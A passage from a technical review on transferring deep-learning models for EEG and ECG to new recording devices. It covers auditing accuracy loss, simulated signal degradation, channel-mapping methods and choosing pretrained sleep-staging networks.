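The table also shows how to split a loss into parts. Let A be the network's kappa on its own equipment and its own kind of patient, B its kappa on the new patients with the old equipment, and C its kappa on the new patients with the new equipment. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B is the loss due to the patients and their scorers, and B − C is the loss due to the equipment. For sleep apnoea, the total loss is 0.31, with 0.10 from the patients and scorers and 0.21 from the channel. For REM sleep behaviour disorder, it is 0.47, with 0.24 from the patients and scorers and 0.23 from the channel. An auditor who didn't measure B would attribute all 0.47 to the channel.

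When only the derivation changes, B is easy to obtain because the same night's recording contains both channels. A new device has to record at the same time as the original equipment. For *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal*, Salfi, Corigliano and colleagues (2026) recorded ten healthy adults at home with a commercial headband and a standard polysomnography amplifier, and kept 35 nights. At lights-off, each person made five sideways eye movements and clenched their teeth five times, and the researchers used the resulting marks to align the two recordings. Two scorers from different centres independently labelled the polysomnography without seeing the headband data, then settled their disagreements together. The SLEEPYLAND ensemble reached a mean kappa of 0.84 on the headband signal without retraining.

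That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using the headband. The researchers had replaced the headband's forehead reference with an electrode on the mastoid, and they didn't record the original derivation at the same time, so they could not measure how much the new reference helped. They also report staging scores only for the headband signal, so B is unknown. Sleep spindles averaged 59 µV on the headband and 70 µV on the laboratory's F4-M1 channel. Salfi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the headband electrode sat further forward and to the side, but the amplifier was also different, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

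Simultaneous recording cannot separate the effect of the new patients from that of the new scorers, because both affect A − B. To help separate them, a scorer from the source laboratory can relabel some of the new nights. If the network agrees much better with that scorer than with the local one, differences in scoring explain part of the loss.

In one study of heartbeat detection, the supposedly better device caused the drop in performance. In *Improving the Efficacy of Deep-Learning Models for Heart Beat Detection*, Bizzego, Gabrieli and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide whether a quarter-second piece of ECG had a heartbeat near its middle. They tested it on healthy people who had worn a medical-grade recorder and a wearable band at the same time. Only 6 to 7% of the pieces contained a beat, which makes plain accuracy misleading, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient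 instead. This is the correlation between predicted and true labels, and it is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance.

The network scored 0.797 on new people from its source datasets, 0.706 on the medical recorder and 0.861 on the wearable. Both devices recorded the same people, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap between their scores. Bizzego and colleagues think the wearable's lower sampling rate and built-in processing may have left less noise in its signal. Retraining the network's last layers raised the scores to 0.803 on the medical recorder and 0.935 on the wearable. Each test set held only six people, and the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling pieces of ECG. Pieces from one person resemble each other, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

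Another way to hold the patient constant is to pass a stored recording through the second device. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, the researchers used a certified ECG simulator to convert 194 hospital recordings into a portable recorder's output format, then ran the same heart-attack detection network on both versions. Any difference in the network's results must come from the conversion or the portable device's electronics and software. The method doesn't test the effects of skin contact, movement and electrode placement, where a portable device may well be weakest.

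All these comparisons need a baseline, because results can differ even when the same device is used twice. Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, tested an ECG machine that sorts patients into four levels of risk for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can come and go. In 149 patients recorded twice within four minutes, the risk level changed in 51%, mostly by one level. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.72. In a separate group of 30 people recorded about 15 minutes apart, it was 0.47. Moving the chest electrodes up one rib space also gave a kappa of 0.47, and moving them down one gave 0.33.

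Rerunning the program on stored recordings always gave the same risk level, so the variation came from the recordings. An ordinary repeat did just as badly as the upward shift, so the shift's 0.47 does not by itself show an effect of misplaced electrodes. The shifts did cause more jumps of two or three levels than the repeat, so placement probably matters as well. But with 30 people, the 95% interval for the repeat runs from 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to rank the conditions with any confidence.

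### Simulated degradation

A researcher without a second device can alter existing recordings, for example by adding a filter or removing a channel. The patients and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) used this method to test four networks that detect epileptic seizures in EEG. They applied 17 simulated equipment changes, one at a time, before each network's own preprocessing, across eight combinations of network and dataset. Of the 136 tests, 34 showed a clear drop in score.

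Reducing the recordings to 100 or 200 samples a second and converting them back made almost no difference, and neither did using a 12-bit converter. A 1–40 Hz filter lowered the F1 score of the network SeizureTransformer from 0.62 to 0.44. Adding slow noise of up to 200 µV, which imitates poor or drying electrode contact, had the worst effect. SeizureTransformer's sensitivity (the share of seizures it detected) fell from 0.57 to 0.06, and its false alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate, so on a hospital ward this failure would look like an absence of seizures.

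The cause was the scaling step. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation before filtering. If σs is the standard deviation of the EEG and σn that of the added noise, the EEG reaches the network multiplied by

g = 1 / √(1 + σn²/σs²)

When the noise is 3.5 times as large as the EEG, g is about 0.27, also the median that Mohammadi and Zarei measured at 200 µV. The later filter removes most of the noise, but by then the seizure waves have shrunk to about a quarter of their normal size.

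Simulation can also show that a simple correction would help. EventNet, another of the four networks, does not filter its input. On a dataset recorded elsewhere, adding a 0.5–40 Hz filter raised its F1 from 0.46 to 0.61. Activity outside the band that the network needed had therefore caused part of what looked like a general failure to transfer.

Results for one network don't carry over well to another. Mohammadi and Zarei could test three networks on both datasets, and for two of them the ranking of harmful changes was similar on each (rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.74). Different networks on the same dataset agreed less, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.71. An audit therefore has to use the network that will be deployed. Weak networks can also appear robust because their scores have little room to fall. One network started with an F1 of 0.08 on one dataset and lost almost nothing.

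Simulations in sleep staging do not always need human labels. Ahangarkiasari and colleagues treated U-Sleep's output on the clean recording as the truth and measured how well its output on a damaged signal agreed with it. Kappa was 0.68 when they kept only 1 to 20 Hz and 0.36 when they kept only 5 to 20 Hz. This method removes scorer error, but the kappa does not show whether the original output was correct.

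Replacing the EEG channel with loud white noise lowered kappa to 0.23. Repeating the usual preprocessing after adding the noise made the drop smaller, so much of it came from the noise's amplitude. A simulation that skips a step the real device's software performs can therefore exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

The bigger weakness is that a simulation contains only the faults its designer thought of. Mohammadi and Zarei chose their settings from general knowledge of EEG equipment and did not measure real faults. Ahangarkiasari and colleagues' adaptation method raised kappa for every simulated fault but had no significant effect on a real dataset from another sleep study. They think this was mainly because that dataset had only 120 recordings, but they could not rule out that the real change was more complex than the simulated ones.

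### Why another dataset is not another device

El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026), in *From wrist to heart*, argue that testing a network on a second dataset should be kept separate from testing it on new equipment. Many papers treat a result on a second dataset as evidence about new equipment, but two hospital datasets may come from very similar machines. Many supposed tests of watches use lead I from a 12-lead hospital recording, with hospital electrodes on a patient who is lying still. A network can pass such a test and still fail on a watch, where the wearer's movement and the device's filters also affect the signal.

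Success on a second dataset may not show that a network will work on other kinds of equipment. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a network built on ECGs from one vendor's hospital system also worked on ECGs from another vendor's system, with no sign that it needed retraining. This is encouraging for moving a network between hospitals. But both systems handle ten-second resting 12-lead ECGs, so the test covers differences in the vendors' processing, not in the set of leads.

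Poor accuracy on a second dataset is also hard to interpret. In *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning*, a network trained on hospital ECGs reached only 40 to 45% accuracy on recordings from smart devices. The smart devices took 300 samples a second, while the hospital data had 100 or 500. The amplitudes and recording lengths also differed, and some waves were wrongly inverted. Any of these differences could have caused the loss, and simple preprocessing could correct several of them. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes standardised preprocessing as essential for avoiding severe drops in performance at sites with different ECG machines.

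El-Medany and colleagues warn that even a proper test on the new device doesn't guarantee the same performance after a firmware update or on the next generation of the hardware.

### How much a small audit can establish

The 95% confidence interval for a mean kappa extends on each side by

margin = t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between patients, n is the number of patients, and t is a factor that depends on n and equals 2.20 for 12 patients. Direct transfer to F3-F4 in healthy people had a standard deviation of 0.16, so an audit of 12 such people would give

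margin = 2.20 × 0.16 / √12 ≈ 0.10

If the audit measured a mean of 0.53, the true mean could plausibly lie between 0.43 and 0.63. This margin of 0.10 is small enough to establish a loss of 0.31 but not a loss of 0.05. The margin would be 0.17 with six patients and 0.07 with 24, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 42 patients.

Comparing two devices on the same people usually reduces the margin of error, because a person who is hard to stage on one device tends to be hard to stage on the other. The researcher subtracts the two kappas for each person and applies the formula to the differences. If the kappas have standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the margin with 12 people falls to 0.06.

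In all these calculations, n is the number of people. Twelve nights contain roughly 11,000 epochs, and using that number as n would make the interval far too narrow. The 35 nights that Salfi and colleagues recorded came from ten people, so the effective sample is much closer to 10 than to 35. Mohammadi and Zarei handle this correctly by resampling whole patients 2,000 times. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the number of people with the disease matters most. El-Medany and colleagues describe a 2022 study of Apple Watch ECGs that had 421 eligible participants, but only 16 of them had the heart weakness that the network was meant to detect. The network's AUROC was 0.885, with an interval from 0.823 to 0.946.

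A small audit can also easily miss the occasional patient for whom the network fails. If all 12 audited patients score above 0.6, up to 22% of future patients could still score below it, at 95% confidence.

### From the audit to a decision

The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the purpose. Confusion between N2 and N3 is tolerable in a study of total sleep time but not in a trial of a drug meant to deepen sleep. The table starts with the causes that are easiest to fix, since correcting a filter setting takes far less work than another round of training. Poor human scoring is not enough reason to reject a channel, because the scoring manual's rules describe other derivations.

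| Audit result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The interval is too wide to tell a harmless loss from a harmful one | 12 patients and a suspected loss of 0.05 | Label more patients first |
| The new device scores close to the old one on the same patients | None of the studies above reports both figures for a sleep device | Do nothing |
| Both devices score below the network's usual level, and retraining does not help | Sleep apnoea on F3-M2: 0.74 before fine-tuning, 0.75 after | Do nothing to the network, and expect lower accuracy in these patients |
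| The loss shrinks after correcting filters, units, polarity or channel order | EventNet: F1 of 0.46 without an added filter, 0.61 with it | Match the inputs, then repeat the audit |
| The loss remains, and a network trained or fine-tuned on the new recordings does clearly better | Healthy people on F3-F4: 0.53 with direct transfer, 0.77 from scratch | Fine-tune; for F3-F4 in sleep apnoea and insomnia, 12 labelled patients were enough to pass 0.6 |
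| The loss remains after fine-tuning, and another channel does better | REM sleep behaviour disorder after fine-tuning: 0.60 on F3-F4, 0.67 on F3-M2 | Reject the channel if the device allows another; otherwise decide whether the lower accuracy is acceptable |

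## Matching new recordings to an existing network without retraining it

Matching transforms each new recording to resemble the network's training data, without changing the network's weights. This usually takes five steps.

| Step | Difference it can remove | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | A different number of samples per second | Frequencies above half the original rate |
| Filter | Activity outside the network's training band | Activity that the recorder has already removed |
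| Rescale | A wrong unit or a constant gain error | The balance between signal and noise |
| Re-reference | A different second electrode | A subtraction that needs an electrode nobody attached |
| Map the channels | A different number, order or set of channels | Activity that no recorded channel picked up |

The order of these steps matters. The program has to filter out fast activity before it lowers the sampling rate, or that activity will appear as false slower waves. It can convert the signal to microvolts early because that conversion treats all channels alike, but any step that divides each channel by its own value should come last, because calculations that combine channels are no longer valid after it.

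### Sampling rate, filters and scale

The correct settings are the ones used for the network's training data, and they vary a good deal between networks. According to *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), the foundation model CBraMod takes 200 samples a second, filtered to 0.3–75 Hz and divided by 100 µV, while the older BENDR takes 256 samples a second, scaled to between −1 and 1. Published settings for the same model can also conflict. The benchmark lists EEGPT's inputs in millivolts, but Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, gave each EEGPT channel a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

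Resampling can give a network the number of samples it expects, but it doesn't restore activity missing from the recording. Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026), in *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, converted recordings stored at 100 samples a second to 200 for CBraMod. The converted files still contain nothing above 50 Hz, although CBraMod's training band reaches 75 Hz.

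Correcting for a filter has the same limitation. A simple high-pass filter at 1 Hz reduces a 0.5 Hz wave to 45% of its amplitude, so a program could multiply the signal at that frequency by 2.2 to compensate. This would also amplify any noise at that frequency that entered after the filter.

Gnassounou, Flamary and Gramfort (2023), in *Convolutional Monge Mapping Normalization for learning on sleep data*, automated this kind of correction, so that nobody needs to know what the recorder's filter did. Their program measures the power of the new recording at each frequency f and compares it with a typical spectrum from the training recordings. It then applies a filter with

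gain(f) = √(p_typical(f) / p_new(f))

The typical power at each frequency is the square of the average square root of the training recordings' powers. Suppose three training recordings have powers of 400, 900 and 1,600 at 1 Hz. Their square roots average 30, so the typical power is 900. A new recording with a power of 225 then needs a gain of 2 at that frequency. The method amplifies weak slow waves whether the recorder weakened them or the patient produces few of them.

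The researchers tested the method on 60 people from each of three sleep datasets, training on one dataset and testing on the same or another. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of epochs labelled correctly in each stage, averaged over the stages. Balanced accuracy averaged 62.7% across the nine pairings with spectrum matching and 58.6% with ordinary scaling of each epoch. The network had also trained on matched recordings, so the gain may not carry over to a network trained without them. Accuracy still fell sharply when the derivation differed. After training on Montreal recordings of Fpz-Cz and Pz-Cz, the network scored 76.2% on other Montreal sleepers but 47.6% on a dataset that had C3-A2 and C4-A1 instead, though the two groups of sleepers also differed in their brain activity.

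Spectrum matching helped less when the training data were more varied. In *PSDNorm*, Gnassounou, Collas and colleagues (2025) trained U-Sleep on nine of ten datasets at a time, about 10,000 people in all, and tested it on the tenth. Matching spectra before the network raised balanced accuracy, averaged over people, only from 78.1% to 78.8%. The input spectra varied little to begin with. Spectrum matching is therefore most promising for a network trained on one small archive.

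Rescaling depends on the choice of divisor, since noise inflates the standard deviation, as it did for SeizureTransformer. Even brief artefacts can do this. Suppose the EEG has a standard deviation of 20 µV and movement artefacts with a standard deviation of 500 µV fill 1% of the night. The standard deviation of the whole channel is

√(0.99 × 20² + 0.01 × 500²) ≈ 54 µV

Dividing by 54 instead of 20 shrinks every brain wave to 37% of its proper size. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, hardly changes. Radke, da Silva Souto and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Automatic Sleep Staging Using a Pre-Gelled Electrode Grid*, divided each channel by this range and clipped values beyond 20 times the range.

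Dividing each channel by its own factor also erases the differences in amplitude between channels. *GANORM* (2025), a study of EEG across the lifespan, preserves them by correcting for amplifier differences with a single factor for the whole recording.

### Re-referencing

Re-referencing replaces the second electrode in a derivation, and it is exact when the recorded channels share an electrode. For the invented slow wave used earlier, with 90 µV at F3, 75 µV at F4 and 10 µV at M2, a device that stores F3-F4 and F4-M2 has

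F3-M2 = (F3-F4) + (F4-M2) = 15 + 65 = 80 µV

A device that stores only F3-F4 has the 15 µV and no information about M2, so no calculation can recover the 80 µV.

Sleep recorders routinely use this arithmetic. In *Pre-gelled Electrode Grid for Self-Applied EEG Sleep Monitoring at Home* (da Silva Souto, Pätzold and colleagues, 2022), the commercial system used for comparison measured its electrodes against Cz, and the researchers derived F3-M2 by subtracting M2-Cz from F3-Cz.

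*Accounting for Linear Transformations of EEG and MEG Data in Source Analysis* represents re-referencing as multiplication by a matrix W = I − R. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the data unchanged, and multiplying by R gives the signal to subtract. For a single reference electrode, R has ones in that electrode's column and zeros elsewhere. For the average reference, which subtracts the mean of all electrodes, every entry of R is one divided by the number of electrodes.

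The average reference can mislead when the montage changes. In the example, the mean of F3, F4 and M2 is 58 µV, so F3 becomes 32 µV. Without M2, the mean is 82.5 µV and F3 becomes 7.5 µV, yet both files would label the channel "F3, average reference".

### One equation for every channel mapping

Re-referencing is a special case of a more general operation. Let X be the new recording, with one row per channel and one column per moment in time. Every mapping discussed here has the form

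X_new = M · X

M has one row for each channel the network takes and one column for each recorded channel. Each entry is the weight of one recorded channel in one new channel. Suppose the network takes Fpz and C4, but the recorder has only Fp1, Fp2 and C4. Fpz lies midway between Fp1 and Fp2, so a reasonable M is

| | Fp1 | Fp2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fpz | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the recorded voltages at some moment are 40, 30 and 12 µV, the new channels are

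Fpz = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 + 0 × 12 = 35 µV

C4 = 0 × 40 + 0 × 30 + 1 × 12 = 12 µV

Radke and colleagues used this average for the Montreal recordings, which have no Fpz electrode.

Weights can also be negative. The trEEGrid, an adhesive grid of electrodes for sleep recording at home, covers one side of the face and the area around the ear. Its electrode R4 sits in front of the ear, R5 sits behind the top of the ear, and the grid measures both against the bone behind the right ear. A line from R4 to R5 points towards the back of the head, so da Silva Souto and colleagues approximated O2-M2 as R5 − R4, which gives R4 a weight of −1 and R5 a weight of +1 in that row of M. If R4 is 8 µV and R5 is 20 µV, the virtual channel is 12 µV.

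The approximation is rough. Twelve people wore the grid and standard electrodes on the same night, and the researchers compared the two signals during sleep spindles. R5 − R4 had a median correlation of only 0.14 with the real O2-M2, so the two share about 2% of their variance. R1, on the forehead, correlated better with F4-M2, at 0.43. *Mind the road*, a 2025 study of simulated driving, uses the same virtual channels and cites the correlations as support because they were significant, though even significant correlations can be weak.

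The matrix M cannot add information, however many rows it has. If a device records four channels, mapping them to nineteen still gives at most four independent signals. Subtracting one channel from another also increases noise. If two channels each have 5 µV of independent noise, their difference has about 7 µV.

### Calculating the weights

The simplest M has a single 1 in each row and selects channels by name. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes doing this with 128-channel recordings, discarding the electrodes between the standard positions because they were not in the models' lists of channel names. Selection can lose too much information. The six datasets in *Physics-informed and Unsupervised Riemannian Domain Adaptation for Machine Learning* (Mellot, Collas and colleagues, 2024) shared only Cz, a channel on the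 midline, which was not enough to distinguish imagined movements of the left and right hand.

**Spherical splines.** This method treats the head as a sphere, fits a smooth surface to the measured voltages and reads off its height at the missing position. The voltage at position p is

V(p) = c₀ + Σ cⱼ · g(p, pⱼ), with Σ cⱼ = 0

where pⱼ is the position of recorded electrode j, and g depends only on the distance between two positions. The program chooses the coefficients c₀ and cⱼ to fit the recorded voltages. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026), which maps 128 electrodes onto 19, gives the function as

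g = (1/4π) · Σ (2n + 1) / [n(n + 1)]⁴ · Pₙ(cos θ), summed over n = 1 to 50

Here θ is the angle between the two positions, measured at the centre of the sphere. The Pₙ are Legendre polynomials, which vary more rapidly with θ as n grows. Their weights fall quickly, from 3/16 for n = 1 to 5/1,296 for n = 2, which keeps the surface smooth.

With two electrodes and a target equally far from both, the two g terms cancel because the coefficients sum to zero. The estimated voltage is then c₀, the average of the two voltages, as in the Fpz example. The weights depend on the electrode positions and a smoothing setting, so the program can calculate M once and reuse it for every patient with the same montage.

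Mellot and colleagues also tested field interpolation, which estimates the electrical sources in a model brain and calculates the voltage they would produce at the missing position. It significantly outperformed spherical splines on four of their six datasets. Far from any electrode, both methods depend mostly on their built-in assumptions.

**Spherical harmonics** are a fixed set of patterns on a sphere. The first is constant, the next three are gradients (left to right, front to back, bottom to top), and later ones have finer detail. Kokate and colleagues used the patterns up to order 4, which gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25 patterns. Each row of M holds the values of one pattern at the recorded electrodes, so the result has 25 rows for any montage. It keeps broad differences across the scalp and loses small local ones. The rows no longer correspond to electrodes, so most networks need an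 additional trained layer to accept them.

**Per-patient covariance re-centring.** The covariance matrix C of an epoch describes how much each channel varies and how closely the channels vary together. The program takes the geometric mean of these matrices over a patient's epochs, C̄, and multiplies the recording by C̄ to the power −1/2. For a single channel, this only scales the signal. If two epochs have variances of 100 and 400 µV², their geometric mean is 200 µV², so the program divides the signal by √200, about 14 µV. With several channels, re-centring also removes their average correlation, so every patient ends up with the same average covariance. The method needs no labels, but it needs a stretch of recording from each patient and can't separate the equipment's contribution from the patient's own.

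**A learned channel mix** sets the entries of M by training on labelled recordings from the new device. The network can remain frozen. Mapping 64 channels to 20 takes 1,280 weights, which is few for a network but still a lot to learn from a dozen people.

Some newer designs use more information to set the weights of the learned mix. *CortexBridge* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates them from electrode positions, a map of brain regions and the signal itself. Adding it to a plain learned mix in front of three frozen foundation models improved balanced accuracy in 13 of 15 tests, with average gains of 0.8, 3.3 and 0.7 percentage points for the three models. Most of the 3.3-point average, which was CBraMod's, came from a 13-point gain on one dataset with nine participants. Its other four gains averaged 0.8 points. The researchers used a single random seed, so gains of that size may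 be chance.

### Fixed mappings against learned ones

Kokate and colleagues compared five ways to match recordings to a model, across five EEG foundation models and five tasks. The methods were each model's built-in handling of channels, spherical splines, spherical harmonics, splines followed by re-centring, and a learned mix. Two tasks involved imagined movements, and the other three involved clinical EEG events, emotions and depression. The researchers tested each combination with the model frozen and with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning sometimes did worse than freezing the model.

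The best fixed or built-in route matched or beat the learned mix in 18 of the 25 model-task pairs, and the seven exceptions were unevenly spread.

| Model | Weights | Input channels | Tasks on which the learned mix won |
|---|---|---|---|
| BENDR | 157 million | Exactly 20 | 3 of 5 |
| Neuro-GPT | 79.5 million | Exactly 22 | 2 of 5 |
| EEGPT | 25.3 million | Any | 1 of 5 |
| LUNA | 7.1 million | Any | 0 of 5 |
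| CBraMod | 5.0 million | Any | 1 of 5 |

BENDR's first layer has a separate set of weights for each of its 20 input positions, so a new montage doesn't fit. A learned mix can adjust its output to suit those weights, which is probably why it did best on the imagined movements and the emotions. Even so, BENDR was no better than guessing on the four-choice tasks until the researchers fine-tuned it, and even its "fixed" routes each needed a newly trained layer. On depression, re-centring did better than the learned mix (84.0% against 82.2%). This is a little surprising, since re-centring removes differences between people and depression is one of them, although it does preserve the timing and rhythm of the signals.

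LUNA is a different kind of exception. It takes the three-dimensional position of each electrode as input and accepts any montage, but a fixed external mapping was better than its built-in handling, and best overall, on all five tasks. On depression, spherical harmonics reached 81.9%, compared with 68.0% for the built-in handling. Kokate and colleagues argue that electrode positions identify where a signal comes from but do not correct differences in the signals' statistics. Steglich and colleagues likewise found that accepting a montage does not guarantee stable predictions on it.

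Adding a learned mix where none is needed can lower a model's score. With CBraMod frozen, its built-in handling scored 44.7% on one set of imagined movements, while the learned mix scored 32.7%. Guessing would score 25%.

The figure of 18 out of 25 somewhat overstates the advantage of the fixed routes, because it compares the best of four with a single learned one. When each route is counted separately across the 50 combinations of model, task and training method, the learned mix won 13, more than any other route. Re-centring won 10, spherical harmonics 9, splines 8 and built-in handling 3, with 7 ties. Only 16 of the 50 gaps between the best route and the runner-up were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The tests also covered repeated training runs on one fixed split of the participants, so they do not show that the same route would win with other patients.

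Kokate and colleagues recommend the mapping that least disrupts how the model already handles channels, and splines when they perform as well as a learned mix. This is sensible for a small cohort because a fixed mapping M can be set without using labelled patients. However, their five tasks did not include sleep staging.

### Imitating standard positions with an adhesive grid

Radke and colleagues tested channel matching for sleep staging on the 12 trEEGrid nights, all from healthy adults. Their network, RobustSleepNet, merges any number of channels into a fixed-size description. They pretrained it on 62 Montreal recordings with three different selections of channels, then applied it to two versions of the grid data. The original has R1, R2, R4 and R5. The re-referenced version has R1, R5 and R5 − R4, which stand in for Fpz, C4 and O2. Every version also includes one eye channel.

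Fine-tuning retrained only the layers that process single epochs. Each run used nine nights for training, two to decide when to stop and one for testing, and the nights were rotated so that each was the test night once. The labels came from standard electrodes worn on the same night. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of kappa over the 12 nights.

| Montreal EEG channels used for pretraining | Grid version | Direct transfer | After training on the grid |
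|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Original | 0.56 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.15 |
| All 20 | Re-referenced | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.70 ± 0.12 |
| Fz, F8, T4 | Original | 0.59 ± 0.14 | 0.69 ± 0.13 |
| Fz, F8, T4 | Re-referenced | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Fpz (averaged), C4, O2 | Original | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.70 ± 0.17 |
| Fpz (averaged), C4, O2 | Re-referenced | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |
| None (training from scratch) | Original | – | 0.63 ± 0.14 |
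| None (training from scratch) | Re-referenced | – | 0.74 ± 0.05 |

Kappa for direct transfer stayed near 0.6 no matter how closely the channels matched. Radke and colleagues suspect that the grid's electrodes are still too far from the standard positions. Fine-tuning helped in every case, most of all when the researchers had both reduced the Montreal channels and re-referenced the grid. Kappa then reached 0.76 to 0.78, compared with about 0.70 on the original grid channels. In the 0.78 case, the F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.62 for N1 and from 0.65 to 0.88 for REM sleep.

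Even without pretraining, re-referencing raised kappa from 0.63 to 0.74, so resemblance to the Montreal channels can't fully explain the improvement. Radke and colleagues point out that R1 and R2 carry similar information, as do R4 and R5, whereas R5 − R4 is new to the network. RobustSleepNet processes the frequencies in each channel separately before it combines the channels, so it probably can't compute the difference between two voltages itself. On the re-referenced grid, pretraining raised kappa by only another 0.02 to 0.04.

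Pretraining on all 20 channels gave a fine-tuned kappa of 0.70 on the re-referenced grid, below the 0.74 from training from scratch. With 12 nights, a standard deviation of 0.12 gives a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the lower score does not prove that the extra channels did harm. The advantage of 0.78 over 0.70 is also uncertain, because the researchers report no paired test and used one random seed throughout.

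For comparison, the expert who labelled the standard recordings reached a kappa of 0.70 when scoring the same nights from the grid. The best fine-tuned networks did better, but they had trained on that expert's labels.

### When matching is enough

Matching alone can be enough when the new device stores the same voltages in another form. Wrong units, a different sampling rate, reordered channels, swapped arm cables and a change of reference that other channels can reverse can all be corrected exactly. When the audit is repeated after the correction, the network should score close to what it did on the old equipment.

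The choice of hardware can also help new recordings match an existing network. For example, Salfi and colleagues used SLEEPYLAND networks, without retraining them, to stage sleep from a headband with a mastoid reference. Those networks had been trained on very large and varied collections, so a network trained on a single archive may handle the remaining differences between new recordings and its training data less well.

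When M has to estimate signals at positions that nobody recorded, matching is only a preparation for fine-tuning. On the re-referenced grid, fine-tuning added 0.14 to 0.18 to the kappa of the two networks pretrained on fewer channels. The F3-F4 recordings of Van Der Aar and colleagues are the extreme case, because M is a single number when there is one input channel and one output channel. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in that case.

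## Choosing the pretrained network

A researcher with a new device can fine-tune a network trained on one dataset with a similar channel, a network trained on many datasets so that it accepts any montage, or a foundation model. These networks differ most in how their first layers handle the input channels.

### One source dataset

Van Der Aar and colleagues started with TinySleepNet pretrained on a single channel, F3-M2. A pretrained network's input weights are tied to its training channels, so a new recording must have the same number of channels in the same order. This is easy with a single channel, and the main remaining mismatch is the derivation.

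The people in the source dataset also matter. Guillot and Thorey (2021), in *RobustSleepNet*, trained the same network design separately on each of eight public sleep datasets and tested each resulting network on the other seven without retraining. They expressed each macro-F1 as a percentage of the score the design reached when trained on the target dataset.

| Source dataset | Nights available | Mean age | Average score on the other seven |
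|---|---|---|---|
| MESA | 250 | 70 | 95.5% |
| SHHS | 250 | 68 | 94.5% |
| MrOS (older men) | 250 | 81 | 91.3% |
| DOD-O (sleep apnoea) | 55 | 46 | 88.2% |
| Montreal archive | 115 | 52 | 86.3% |
| Sleep-EDF | 197 | 55 | 84.7% |
| DOD-H (healthy) | 25 | 35 | 81.6% |
| CAP (many disorders) | 106 | 45 | 74.3% |

The datasets of older people made the best sources. Training on MrOS gave 93% on the young, healthy sleepers of DOD-H, but training on DOD-H gave only 65% on MrOS. Guillot and Thorey think that older people's sleep varies more, so training on it covers most of the patterns found in young people's sleep. The three best sources also had the most nights, and their scorers came from several centres, which could also explain the result. CAP came from a single centre and covered a wide range of sleep disorders.

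### Networks that accept any montage

Guillot and Thorey designed RobustSleepNet for clinics whose montage matches no available source dataset. It converts each channel to a spectrogram, then standardises each frequency over a window of about ten minutes, which removes any constant gain error and most of the effect of a filter. This also removes absolute amplitude, so the network can't apply a 75 µV threshold and has to recognise deep sleep by the rise and fall of slow-wave activity.

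An attention layer then merges the channels. It gives channel c a score s(c), which depends on the channel's content, and turns the scores into weights:

α(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k)), summed over all recorded channels k

The output is the average of the channels with these weights. If three channels score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third electrode falls off, the first two get 0.73 and 0.27, and the output keeps the same size. RobustSleepNet has four of these layers side by side, so the later layers always receive four merged channels, whatever the number or order of the recorded ones. All the weights are positive, so the layer cannot subtract one channel from another, which is another reason why re-referencing the ear grid helped this network.

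U-Sleep has two fixed inputs, one for an EEG channel and one for an eye channel. Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2021) trained it on 13 datasets and drew a random EEG channel and a random eye channel for every training sample, so that it could not rely on particular electrode positions. On a new recording, U-Sleep runs on every possible pair and takes a majority vote, so a recording with six EEG and two eye channels needs twelve runs.

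This training made U-Sleep tolerant of electrode position but not of input order. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2025) reports that U-Sleep's macro-F1 fell by 16 to 20 points when the EEG and eye channels were swapped. The paper's own network, also called AnySleep, passes each channel separately through the same layers and merges the results with attention at 13 depths. Its macro-F1 stayed between 72.6% and 76.0% across all pairs of eye, frontal, central and occipital channels, and was 71.0% with the worst single channel.

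AnySleep's advantage over U-Sleep was much smaller on complete recordings. On eight datasets from outside its training data, AnySleep averaged 77.7% and U-Sleep 76.8%. Merging all the channels at the start of the network gave only 75.2%, while merging them just before the output gave 77.4%, so the early layers seem to work best on one channel at a time.

Training on varied channels can work as well as training on the recommended ones. In *U-Sleep's resilience to AASM guidelines*, Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2022) found that a bug had made the original U-Sleep code use random derivations instead of the recommended ones. They retrained the network with the proper derivations and tested both versions on patients from a hospital in Bern. Both scored 72.5%, though the random version was better at N1 and N3 and worse at the other stages.

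### Accuracy without local training

To test RobustSleepNet on unseen data, Guillot and Thorey left out each of the eight datasets in turn and trained the network on the other seven. They compared the macro-F1 scores from direct transfer with those from training from scratch or fine-tuning on the omitted dataset.

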